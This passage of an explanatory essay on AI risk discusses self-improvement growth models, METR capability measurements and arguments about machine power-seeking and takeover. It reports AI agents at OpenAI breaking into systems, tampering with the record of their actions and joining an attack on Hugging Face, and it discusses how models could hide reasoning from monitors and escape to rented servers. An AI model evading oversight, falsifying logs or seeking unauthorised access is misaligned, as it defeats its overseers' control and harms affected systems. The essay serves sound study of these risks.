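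Warnings also have to reach the people who could use them. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study. At a press event in July, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman dodged questions about the incident because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its full account on August 26, five weeks after it first disclosed its involvement. That is quick for an investigation of this size, but other developers were running similar tests in the meantime.

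Cotra doubts that the next warning will be so clear. She points out that the agents in July were not trying very hard to hide from people, and thinks they easily could have if people rather than an automated scorer had stood in their way. A future group might hide its activity better, and a company might play down what it found. Her forecast that agents could soon keep a hidden group running inside an AI company depends on this kind of concealment.

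Two results make it less likely that serious misconduct is common but unnoticed, though neither rules out skilful deception. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as serious. OpenAI's monitoring also caught the July 19 break-in the same day.

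Much of this detection relies on models writing out their reasoning so that people and other software can read it. Monitoring this reasoning has already failed once without any apparent attempt to deceive. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because, based on the model's reasoning, it took everything to be simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed.

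The agents at OpenAI tampered with the record of their actions but did not try to disguise their reasoning, and one of them assumed that its thoughts might not be logged. Their information about the scorer came from a published paper. Later models may learn from published accounts of these incidents that investigators read a model's reasoning as well as the record of its actions.

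## Whether AI improvement could run away

Careful development needs time to notice a fault, understand it and correct it. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in. If AI improved much faster, then by the time investigators finished studying a system, its developer would already have replaced it with a far more capable one. The extreme case is runaway improvement, the loop that Good described in 1965.

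As AI systems get better at AI research, they do more of it or do it faster, so the next generation arrives sooner. But researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Improvement runs away only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of making further improvements.

### A growth model

Economists who study innovation use a simple equation for this. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much it achieves with a given amount of computing, and let R be research effort:

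growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 1, doubling the quality of the software halves the growth from the same effort.

While people do the research, R depends on how many researchers companies hire. If AI does all of it, R rises with A. In the simplest case, R is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with 1 as the dividing line.

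If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. If λ is 0.8 instead, the growth rate falls with each doubling, and the next one takes about 1.15 times as long.

Small differences of this kind add up. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. At a constant pace, ten doublings would take five years. If r is 1.2, they would take just under three years, and the tenth would take less than two months. If r is 0.8, they would take about ten years, and the tenth would take 21 months. If the harm AI could do grew in step with its software, people who saw a danger ten doublings ahead would have more than three times as long to prepare in the slow case as in the fast one.

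### What the model leaves out

With r at 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what software can get out of a given computer. The model is therefore useful only until software reaches that limit, and nobody knows how far away it is.

The model also assumes that AI does all the research from the start. In practice AI takes over gradually, and people slow the research wherever they still have to do part of it. Training a large system can take months however clever the researchers are, much like Pinker's year-long drug trial. Better chips, however, can keep AI improving even if r is below 1.

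The most important omission may be the jump in research effort when AI takes over the research. Suppose software has been doubling every six months, and automation suddenly makes progress eight times as fast. Even with r at 0.8, the next 15 doublings would take about three years instead of seven and a half, and progress would then return to its old pace. This would not be runaway improvement in the strict sense, but developers would have to cope with more than seven years of progress in about three.

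### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r in a fully automated laboratory, so researchers estimate it from the history of human research. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in research effort only offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. If quality doubled six times while effort doubled five times, r would be 6/5, or 1.2.

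In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI published estimates of r of about 0.8 for a leading chess program and about 1.4 for image-recognition software. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden put r for AI research between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central guess of 1.2. They guessed that full automation would at first speed up software progress about eightfold. They gave about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten.

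The range matters more than the central guess because it includes both improvement that runs away and improvement that slows to a stop. The evidence behind it is also thin. Davidson and Houlden draw heavily on the estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, as did an earlier Forethought paper, so neither paper independently confirms the other. Computers also became much more powerful over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better machines.

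### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the singularity hypothesis, the idea that human-level AI would lead to rapid improvement far beyond the human level. He criticizes a 2010 argument by David Chalmers that human-level AI would soon produce AI better than most humans, which would soon produce AI far above the human level. As Bales and colleagues explain, the last step depends on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad also criticizes an argument by Bostrom, who compares the effort that goes into improving AI with the "recalcitrance" of the problem, meaning how hard it is to make progress on. Bostrom expects AI to improve rapidly once AI supplies most of the effort.

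In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that runaway AI improvement is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom offer too little. He doubts the claim because good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and computers need energy and materials that are in limited supply. He adds that enormous growth in computing power has often brought only modest, steady gains in what computers can do, such as how well they play chess.

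Thorstad's best-known example of ideas getting harder to find comes from computer chips. Keeping up the usual pace of improvement took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This shows that the difficulty rose, but r can still be well above 1. The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over the period, while the number of researchers doubled only a little over four times. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an r of about 5. This overstates r because chipmakers also spent more and more on equipment, and the result may not carry over to software. Still, Thorstad needs to show how fast ideas get harder to find, not merely that they do.

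Bales and colleagues sympathize with his call for more evidence but think the proportionality thesis is less outlandish than it looks. It only has to hold until AI is far above the human level. It can also work indirectly. A system that is 10 percent better might give human engineers ideas for improving a different one, perhaps after years of trial and error. This indirect route makes the thesis easier to believe but also less alarming, because years between steps would give careful developers the time they need.

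They also raise a problem for both sides, which is that "proportionate" means something only if intelligence comes in amounts. If people can rank two systems but cannot say that one is 1.2 times as intelligent as the other, nobody can state the thesis. The growth model avoids this problem by measuring how much computing the software saves. But savings in computing are not the same as gains in ability, and Thorstad's point about modest gains applies to how much ability those savings produce. Ten doublings of A might transform what AI can do, or might only let it do the same things with less computing.

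AI systems might also choose not to improve themselves. Bales and colleagues cite Peter Salib's argument that an AI might refuse to build a better successor because it could not control the successor's goals. That might restrain an AI acting on its own behalf, but today companies decide whether to train the next system.

As part of the sceptical case, Thorstad and several other writers expected the rapid gains of recent decades to level off in the near future, according to Bales and colleagues. By late 2026, the gains had not levelled off.

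### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which need the same scarce chips as other AI work. Automation could add millions of researchers, but it would not by itself increase the number of chips available for their experiments.

Suppose research effort depends equally on labour, L, and on the computing available for experiments, K:

R = √(L × K)

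If K is fixed, doubling the labour raises R by only 41 percent. If better AI adds only to labour, R rises with the square root of A, and improvement runs away only if r is above 2. Davidson and Houlden's central guess for r, 1.2, would be too low. A stricter view is that extra labour is useless without extra computing. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, was among those who argued in 2025 that limited computing would hold back a software-only explosion.

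Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If so, A raises K as well as L, and the threshold drops back to 1. The dispute is then largely about whether better algorithms reduce the computing needed for the experiments that matter most. They probably do for small experiments. But some methods may prove useful only in training runs larger than any before, and software that saves computing doesn't help much if the point of the experiment is to use more of it.

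### The doubled pace at Anthropic

The best evidence on this dispute comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

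The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

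A speed-up is evidence of the loop only if AI caused it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

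It also matters whether progress jumped once or is now on a steeper path. One good idea could cause a jump, whereas the self-improvement loop should keep progress fast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, but that including unreleased models makes the steeper path much more likely. People who see only public models may therefore learn of an acceleration late.

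Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing, whose growth rates add up. If each contributed half of past progress and computing kept growing at its old pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally to algorithmic progress, as in the square-root formula, tripling its pace through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Progress also gets harder as it speeds up, so Cotra estimates a boost of roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff put their own boost at about twelvefold. Both estimates are uncertain, since Cotra's depends on simple assumptions and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

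Cotra's reasoning also shows why a doubled pace can't simply be projected forward. Just to hold that pace, AI has to keep adding research labour faster than companies used to add it by hiring. She uses the phrase "naive extrapolation" for the projection in which the acceleration compounds and AI reaches superintelligence within a year.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) divides the loop into three steps: better AI adds research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, but he is only slightly more confident about the third. Computing could be the bottleneck in the second. Progress doubled even though the growth of computing had not sped up, so the view that extra labour is useless without more computing looks wrong so far. Computing may still become a bottleneck later,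 and Davidson concludes that it "could go either way".

### How much of the research AI does

Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, according to Scientific American. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

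METR's Thomas Kwa has argued that writing eight times as much code does not produce eight times as much research. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, the researcher would finish projects only 1.8 times as fast. Some of the extra code also goes into testing ideas that would not have seemed worth the effort when coding took more work.

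OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as measures such as code written and experiments run, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

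The agents perform unevenly across tasks, according to figures that OpenAI released in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

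AI models also have weak judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. If people continue to make most of these judgements, they will limit how fast AI can improve itself and will have more chances to notice what the machines are doing.

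### Time horizons

The most widely used measure of progress is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and times them, then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It fits a curve to the agent's results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is how long the task takes a person and k is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time.

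*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete, double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks they can do. The horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do half of any job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. The people METR times are skilled but new to the project, so an employee who knew it would often be quicker.

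Some of the uncertainty affects the length of the horizon more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. METR may also have hired better people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but this bias remains untested.

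Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is not always equally difficult, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes progress look too fast in the period when models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, but the latest models are well beyond it.

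The gap between test tasks and real work is harder to dismiss. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons estimated from METR's data at an 80 percent success rate were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed the same, real work would follow the same trend later. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Four months is a short period, but the internal figures measure the work that the loop of AI improving AI depends on.

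### Acceleration or fast steady growth

With r above 1, each doubling would take less time than the one before. Growth with a constant doubling time is steady by comparison, even if it looks explosive on an ordinary graph. For example, something that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year.

METR's doubling time has shrunk, but apparently in one step. In January, METR (2026) put it at 196 days since 2019 and about 131 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that update, estimated that horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and were now growing about tenfold. It attributed the change to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 once this took up a sizeable share of computing. The November figure is still about tenfold, so growth stayed fast but steady while AI was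 taking over much more of the research.

METR also tried fitting a hyperbola, the curve that the growth model produces when r is above 1, but an exponential fitted much better. That test used AI models released up to March 2025, before AI did much of the research, so it can't rule out a change since then.

Hardware growth is not clearly accelerating. Davidson notes that research labour has started to grow faster but computing has not. Li's figure for growth in the capacity to run agents covers only one year, so it can't show whether that growth is speeding up. Anyone who expects AI to run away soon is therefore relying on improvements in software.

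Revenue growth is a poor guide to whether AI progress is accelerating. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined growth rate rose, even though neither company was growing faster than before.

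Of these measurements, only the assessment of Anthropic shows a recent acceleration that AI probably caused. It covers one company and one year, and the effect is weaker across the industry. A year at double the old pace could be the start of a runaway, or it could be a one-time increase that came as agents became good enough to do much of the coding. A second doubling of the pace, without faster growth in computing, would be much stronger evidence of a runaway.

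Careful developers could run short of time even if AI improvement doesn't run away. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even with no further acceleration, and he doesn't think people can handle that pace. Evaluators are already struggling with the current one. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it published results from harder tasks in November. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons more than tripled between May and November.

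## How to estimate the risk of machine dominance

However fast AI improves, machines will seize power only if they try to. An estimate of the risk therefore has to start with whether a machine would have a reason to try.

### When a bid for power pays

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes three kinds of conditions an AI must meet before it would seek power as a means to another goal. The first kind concerns agency. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them, stick to them long enough to finish, and consider plans that involve escaping human control. A chatbot can describe a bank robbery in detail without planning one.

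The second kind concerns motivation. The AI must care about results in the world, and it must plan far enough ahead for power to be useful. If it has ten minutes to finish a coding task, extra computing power might help, but it may not have time to steal any. How far ahead it must plan depends on what it is trying to gain. OpenAI's agents gained useful access to other systems within days, whereas taking over a country would presumably take much longer.

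The third kind concerns incentives. Seeking power must be the AI's best option overall, given everything it wants and everything that could go wrong.

Carlsmith expects AI to meet the first two kinds of conditions by default, or come close, because companies want systems that can do long jobs, like helping a business grow over five years. Many other jobs are too short for seizing power to be useful. But an AI could also develop long-term aims by accident, for instance if a model trained to be harmless came to care about preventing harm in the distant future. Carlsmith is much less sure about incentives, which he thinks he and others had analysed too loosely.

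His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. She would have to lie and steal, and then live abroad under a false name. If she fails, she may go to prison. If she does nothing, she keeps a job that she may or may not like. Carlsmith gives no formula, but a simplified version of his account is that the attempt pays if

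pA − (1 − p)F − I > S

Here p is the chance of success, A is the value of the power or money gained, F is how much she dislikes failure, I is how much she dislikes the means, and S is her satisfaction with behaving well. Suppose A is 100, F is 60, I is 20 and S is 10. With p at 0.5, the left side is 50 − 30 − 20, or zero, so she stays honest. Rearranging the formula gives the chance of success at which she would change her mind:

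p > (S + I + F)/(A + F)

With these numbers the threshold is 90/160, or about 0.56. If she faced no penalty for failing, because nobody would trace a failed attempt to her, the threshold would fall to 0.30 and she would go ahead.

The formula assigns scruples a finite value, although some people would not steal for any sum. It also subtracts that full value whether or not she succeeds. It still shows how the punishment needed to deter her grows as success becomes more likely. F would have to be 1,300 if her chance of success were 95 percent, and 6,900 if it were 99 percent. If she were certain to succeed, no punishment for failure would make any difference.

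This explains why the classic argument for machine takeover relied so heavily on superintelligence. A machine with an overwhelming advantage could ignore F. It would also have so many routes to power that it could probably find one it had few objections to, which would reduce I as well. The only remaining question is whether A is greater than S. Power helps at least a little with most goals, so the argument requires only a weak form of instrumental convergence.

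For AI short of superintelligence, all the terms matter, so showing that power would be useful to a machine is far from enough to show that it would try to take power. People can also change the terms. Better monitoring lowers p, and training may raise I. Giving the AI more of what it wants for behaving well raises S, and raising S from 10 to 40 moves the threshold from 0.56 to 0.75. Carlsmith calls shaping an AI's aims "motivation control" and shaping its choices "option control". Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that theft is wrong and by making it difficult to steal.

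### Attempts that cannot succeed

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI knows its chances of success. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that a capable AI with poor judgement might attempt a takeover with no plausible chance of working. Training could make a model tend to seek power for its own sake, either by rewarding such behaviour or by giving the model the character of someone who would behave that way. Because AI's abilities are uneven, a model may be excellent at hacking yet bad at judging whether a particular hack advances a larger plan.

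The p in the formula is the machine's own estimate of its chance of success. Suppose its real chance is 1 percent but it believes it has a 70 percent chance. With the earlier numbers, it values the attempt at 70 − 18 − 20, or 32, which is more than the 10 it gets from behaving well. It will almost certainly fail to take over, but any of its break-ins along the way may still succeed.

Taylor concludes that machines that overestimate their chances will become dangerous earlier than machines that judge their chances well. Taylor also concludes that developers should put more effort into option control, because the threat of being caught does little to deter a machine that is wrongly confident it won't be.

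A hopeless attempt cannot establish machine dominance, though, and its failure would probably alert people. Poor judgement can also make a machine underestimate its chances and not try when it could have succeeded. Taylor's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect serious damage from AI short of superintelligence than to expect machine dominance.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

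Several researchers have tried to show mathematically that most intelligent agents would seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that their theorems do not establish what the case for a takeover requires. He separates three claims that other writers often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore seek power.
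- They would seek so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he writes that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. In the formula, the first claim shows only that A is above zero, while the third claim requires A to outweigh everything else, including any dislike the machine has of disempowering billions of people.

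Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their imaginary agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward. They define the power of a state, s, as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward the agent can get from state s by following the best plan. Later rewards count for less, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much they count. R(s) is the reward in state s itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E is the average over the rewards the states might have.

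Turner and colleagues prove that, roughly, if you shuffle the rewards among the states, a state that leaves more options open has more power under most shufflings. Shutdown leaves only one option. Suppose an agent cares mainly about the long run and can either switch itself off or enter a room with nine places to settle, and each of these ten endings has a different reward. If you shuffle the rewards at random, being switched off is the best ending only one time in ten, so the agent stays on the other nine times.

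One of Thorstad's objections is that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to gather resources at the expense of others. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce a machine's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad also shows that the counting argument can prove too much. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the machine can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states and the room still has nine, the best ending will be in Dreamland 90 times out of 99. By the same reasoning, most machines would choose to enter Dreamland. An intelligent machine would presumably notice that the 90 states are nearly identical, but then the number of states is a poor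 guide to what it will do, which undermines the original argument too.

Thorstad's most damaging objection is that nobody chooses an AI's values by shuffling numbers among outcomes. He says he might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Similarly, developers train an AI toward particular values and may get close to them. MIRI and its critics disagree about how close training gets, and the theorem does not settle that question.

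*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the argument, also raises the "wise fool" problem, which resembles Pinker's complaint about literal-minded machines. The theorems assume a machine clever enough to overthrow humanity, yet model it with tools too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. The paper examines a theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which a superintelligence divides its resources among regions of the universe and drains any region it is indifferent to. This is alarming only if the superintelligence is indifferent to the region where people live, which requires a separate argument.

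Thorstad's case for optimism is less convincing than his case against the theorems. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could identify an atrocity, but OpenAI's agents also identified the attack on Hugging Face as out of bounds, and many joined it anyway. Thorstad is more convincing when he writes that no known case of a machine learning the wrong goal comes close to the kind of goal a takeover would require. The OpenAI agents fit this claim, since their goal was to pass a test.

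Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and doubts that the idea was ever clear enough to predict anything, while admitting to being no expert in the field. That seems too strong, because researchers can test the idea by giving agents tasks on which extra access would help and counting how often they take it without permission. But we can't infer from such a count, or from the theorems, how likely an agent that takes some power is to take all of it, so any estimate of that probability has to rest partly on judgement.

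### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known step-by-step estimate of the risk is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that can outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as hacking, science or persuasion, and that also make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. To estimate the chance that six premises will all be true by 2070, he gives each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the probabilities.

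| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek unintended power in use are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to release | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some released systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
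| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The sixth premise is about how bad the outcome would be, so the relevant figure for the risk of machine dominance itself is the 5.4 percent reached after the fifth premise.

Carlsmith has some doubts about the second premise, mainly because collections of specialized tools might do the work without any one system planning strategically. On the third, he thinks it would be very hard to build a perfectly safe system, but perhaps not to build one that is safe enough in the situations it actually encounters. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, unless the AI is actively deceiving its developers. On the fourth, he expects warning signs before any trillion-dollar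 failure, and strong incentives to respond to them. The fifth requires a very large further step, since $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

The result is sensitive to the third premise, which is the main point of dispute over careful development. Raising that premise's probability alone from 40 to 70 percent raises the total from about 5 to about 9 percent. MIRI would put the premise at 70 percent or higher, while LeCun would put it below 40.

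The estimate can also change over time. Someone who thinks today's agents already satisfy the first two premises can set both to 100 percent, which raises the total to almost 10 percent even if their view of how hard alignment is stays the same. Whether these agents understand power well enough to qualify is debatable.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. He has always asked readers to treat his figures as tentative. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the six premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. He also says that the people he discusses the subject with are heavily selected for being worried about it.

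### Two ways to get the arithmetic wrong

Multiplying many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Suppose an AI's monitoring fails to notice an escape 10 percent of the time, and the emergency shutdown fails 10 percent of the time. If the two failures are independent, both happen 1 percent of the time. But an AI that can fool the monitor may well be able to disable the shutdown too. If the shutdown fails in 60 percent of the cases where the monitor has already failed, the combined risk is 6 percent. The rule for two events, X and Y, is

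P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

Carlsmith follows this rule, because each of his estimates assumes the earlier premises are true, but doing so is psychologically difficult. To estimate the probability of the fifth premise, you have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already seized enough power to do $1 trillion of damage despite every warning, and then ask what else must be wrong in that world. People who don't imagine it fully will give too low a figure.

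The number of steps also affects the estimate, because people are often reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Six steps at 90 percent each give a total of 53 percent. If someone splits each step in two and again puts 90 percent on every part, the total falls to 28 percent, although the argument hasn't changed. Carlsmith checked for this by redoing his estimate with only three premises, and again got about 5 percent. He admits the check is weak, since he already knew the first answer. But with fewer steps, a single vague premise can hide several things that all have to happen.

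The opposite mistake is to estimate the risk from one route carefully and treat the result as the total. Carlsmith's six premises leave out AI that helps a person seize power, harm from badly aligned AI that doesn't seek power, and the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Carlsmith points out that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false, for example if people built it out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

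Suppose three routes to machine dominance have chances of 5, 4 and 3 percent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97) ≈ 11.5 percent

The total risk can't be lower than the largest single risk or higher than the sum of them all. It would be 12 percent if no two routes to machine dominance could happen together, and 5 percent if the smaller risks arose only in worlds where the largest also happened. These limits are a useful check when nobody knows how closely the routes are connected.

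The framing of the question can also raise or lower the estimate. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to occur, rather than what has to go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares raised a similar concern. If safety requires five independent things to go right, each with a 90 percent chance, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 41 percent. But treating connected events as independent can exaggerate the risk in this framing, just as it can understate the risk in Carlsmith's. A world that solves alignment early, for example, will probably have better security as well. The two framings are most useful together, because if someone's probabilities of catastrophe and of safety don't add up to 100 percent, at least one of them is wrong.

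### Mapping the routes

Some researchers map how a disaster could happen without estimating how likely it is. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks a risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model's knowledge of how to make one, the event is its release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the model's ability as the hazard because the same knowledge could also serve medicine. He then maps the steps from hazard to harm so that people can look for ways to interrupt each one.

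A map of the risk from an escaped AI might start with a model that can break into computers. The model finds a connection to the internet, copies itself to a rented server, earns money to rent more, and becomes too widespread for anyone to remove. A laboratory can test the first step, and a cloud company can check who is renting its servers, but neither could learn what to do from a single risk estimate like 5 percent.

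Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether one AI or several cause it. He treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, which helps to avoid counting only one route. But any such classification covers only the routes somebody has thought of, and a detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one just because it is easier to picture.

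Barrett and colleagues adapt a form of hazard analysis from safety engineering that treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst starts with the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, rather than with a story. The analyst then draws who or what controls each part of the system, asks which commands would be unsafe if given, left out or given at the wrong time, and looks for the causes.

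In the hospital, a doctor supervises the AI that sets drug doses. The loss is a patient's death, and the dangerous state is a dose above the safe limit. The doctor might fail to stop the AI because the screen shows old data, the stop button's signal doesn't reach the pump, or an update has changed how the AI behaves and nobody told the doctor. Each cause suggests a specific repair, and people can find these causes without guessing a probability or deciding whether the AI has aims of its own.

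The method works best on systems with clear boundaries. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate it on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages. They say that they haven't fully covered multi-agent or self-improving systems, that the method doesn't address alignment, and that nobody knows whether it would work for superintelligence. It is therefore a good way to make a hospital or a ministry safer, but we can't use it to determine how worried to be about machine dominance.

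### Expert estimates

Published estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to more than 90 percent, which is the figure MIRI's leaders give if governments don't act. Dario Amodei's estimate is 10 to 25 percent. In November 2026, Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models more for high scores than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

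Sceptics are less inclined to give numbers. LeCun has said he has zero concerns about human extinction, which implies a probability near zero. Steckler thinks rogue AI is unlikely to overthrow governments by military force. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on such probabilities.

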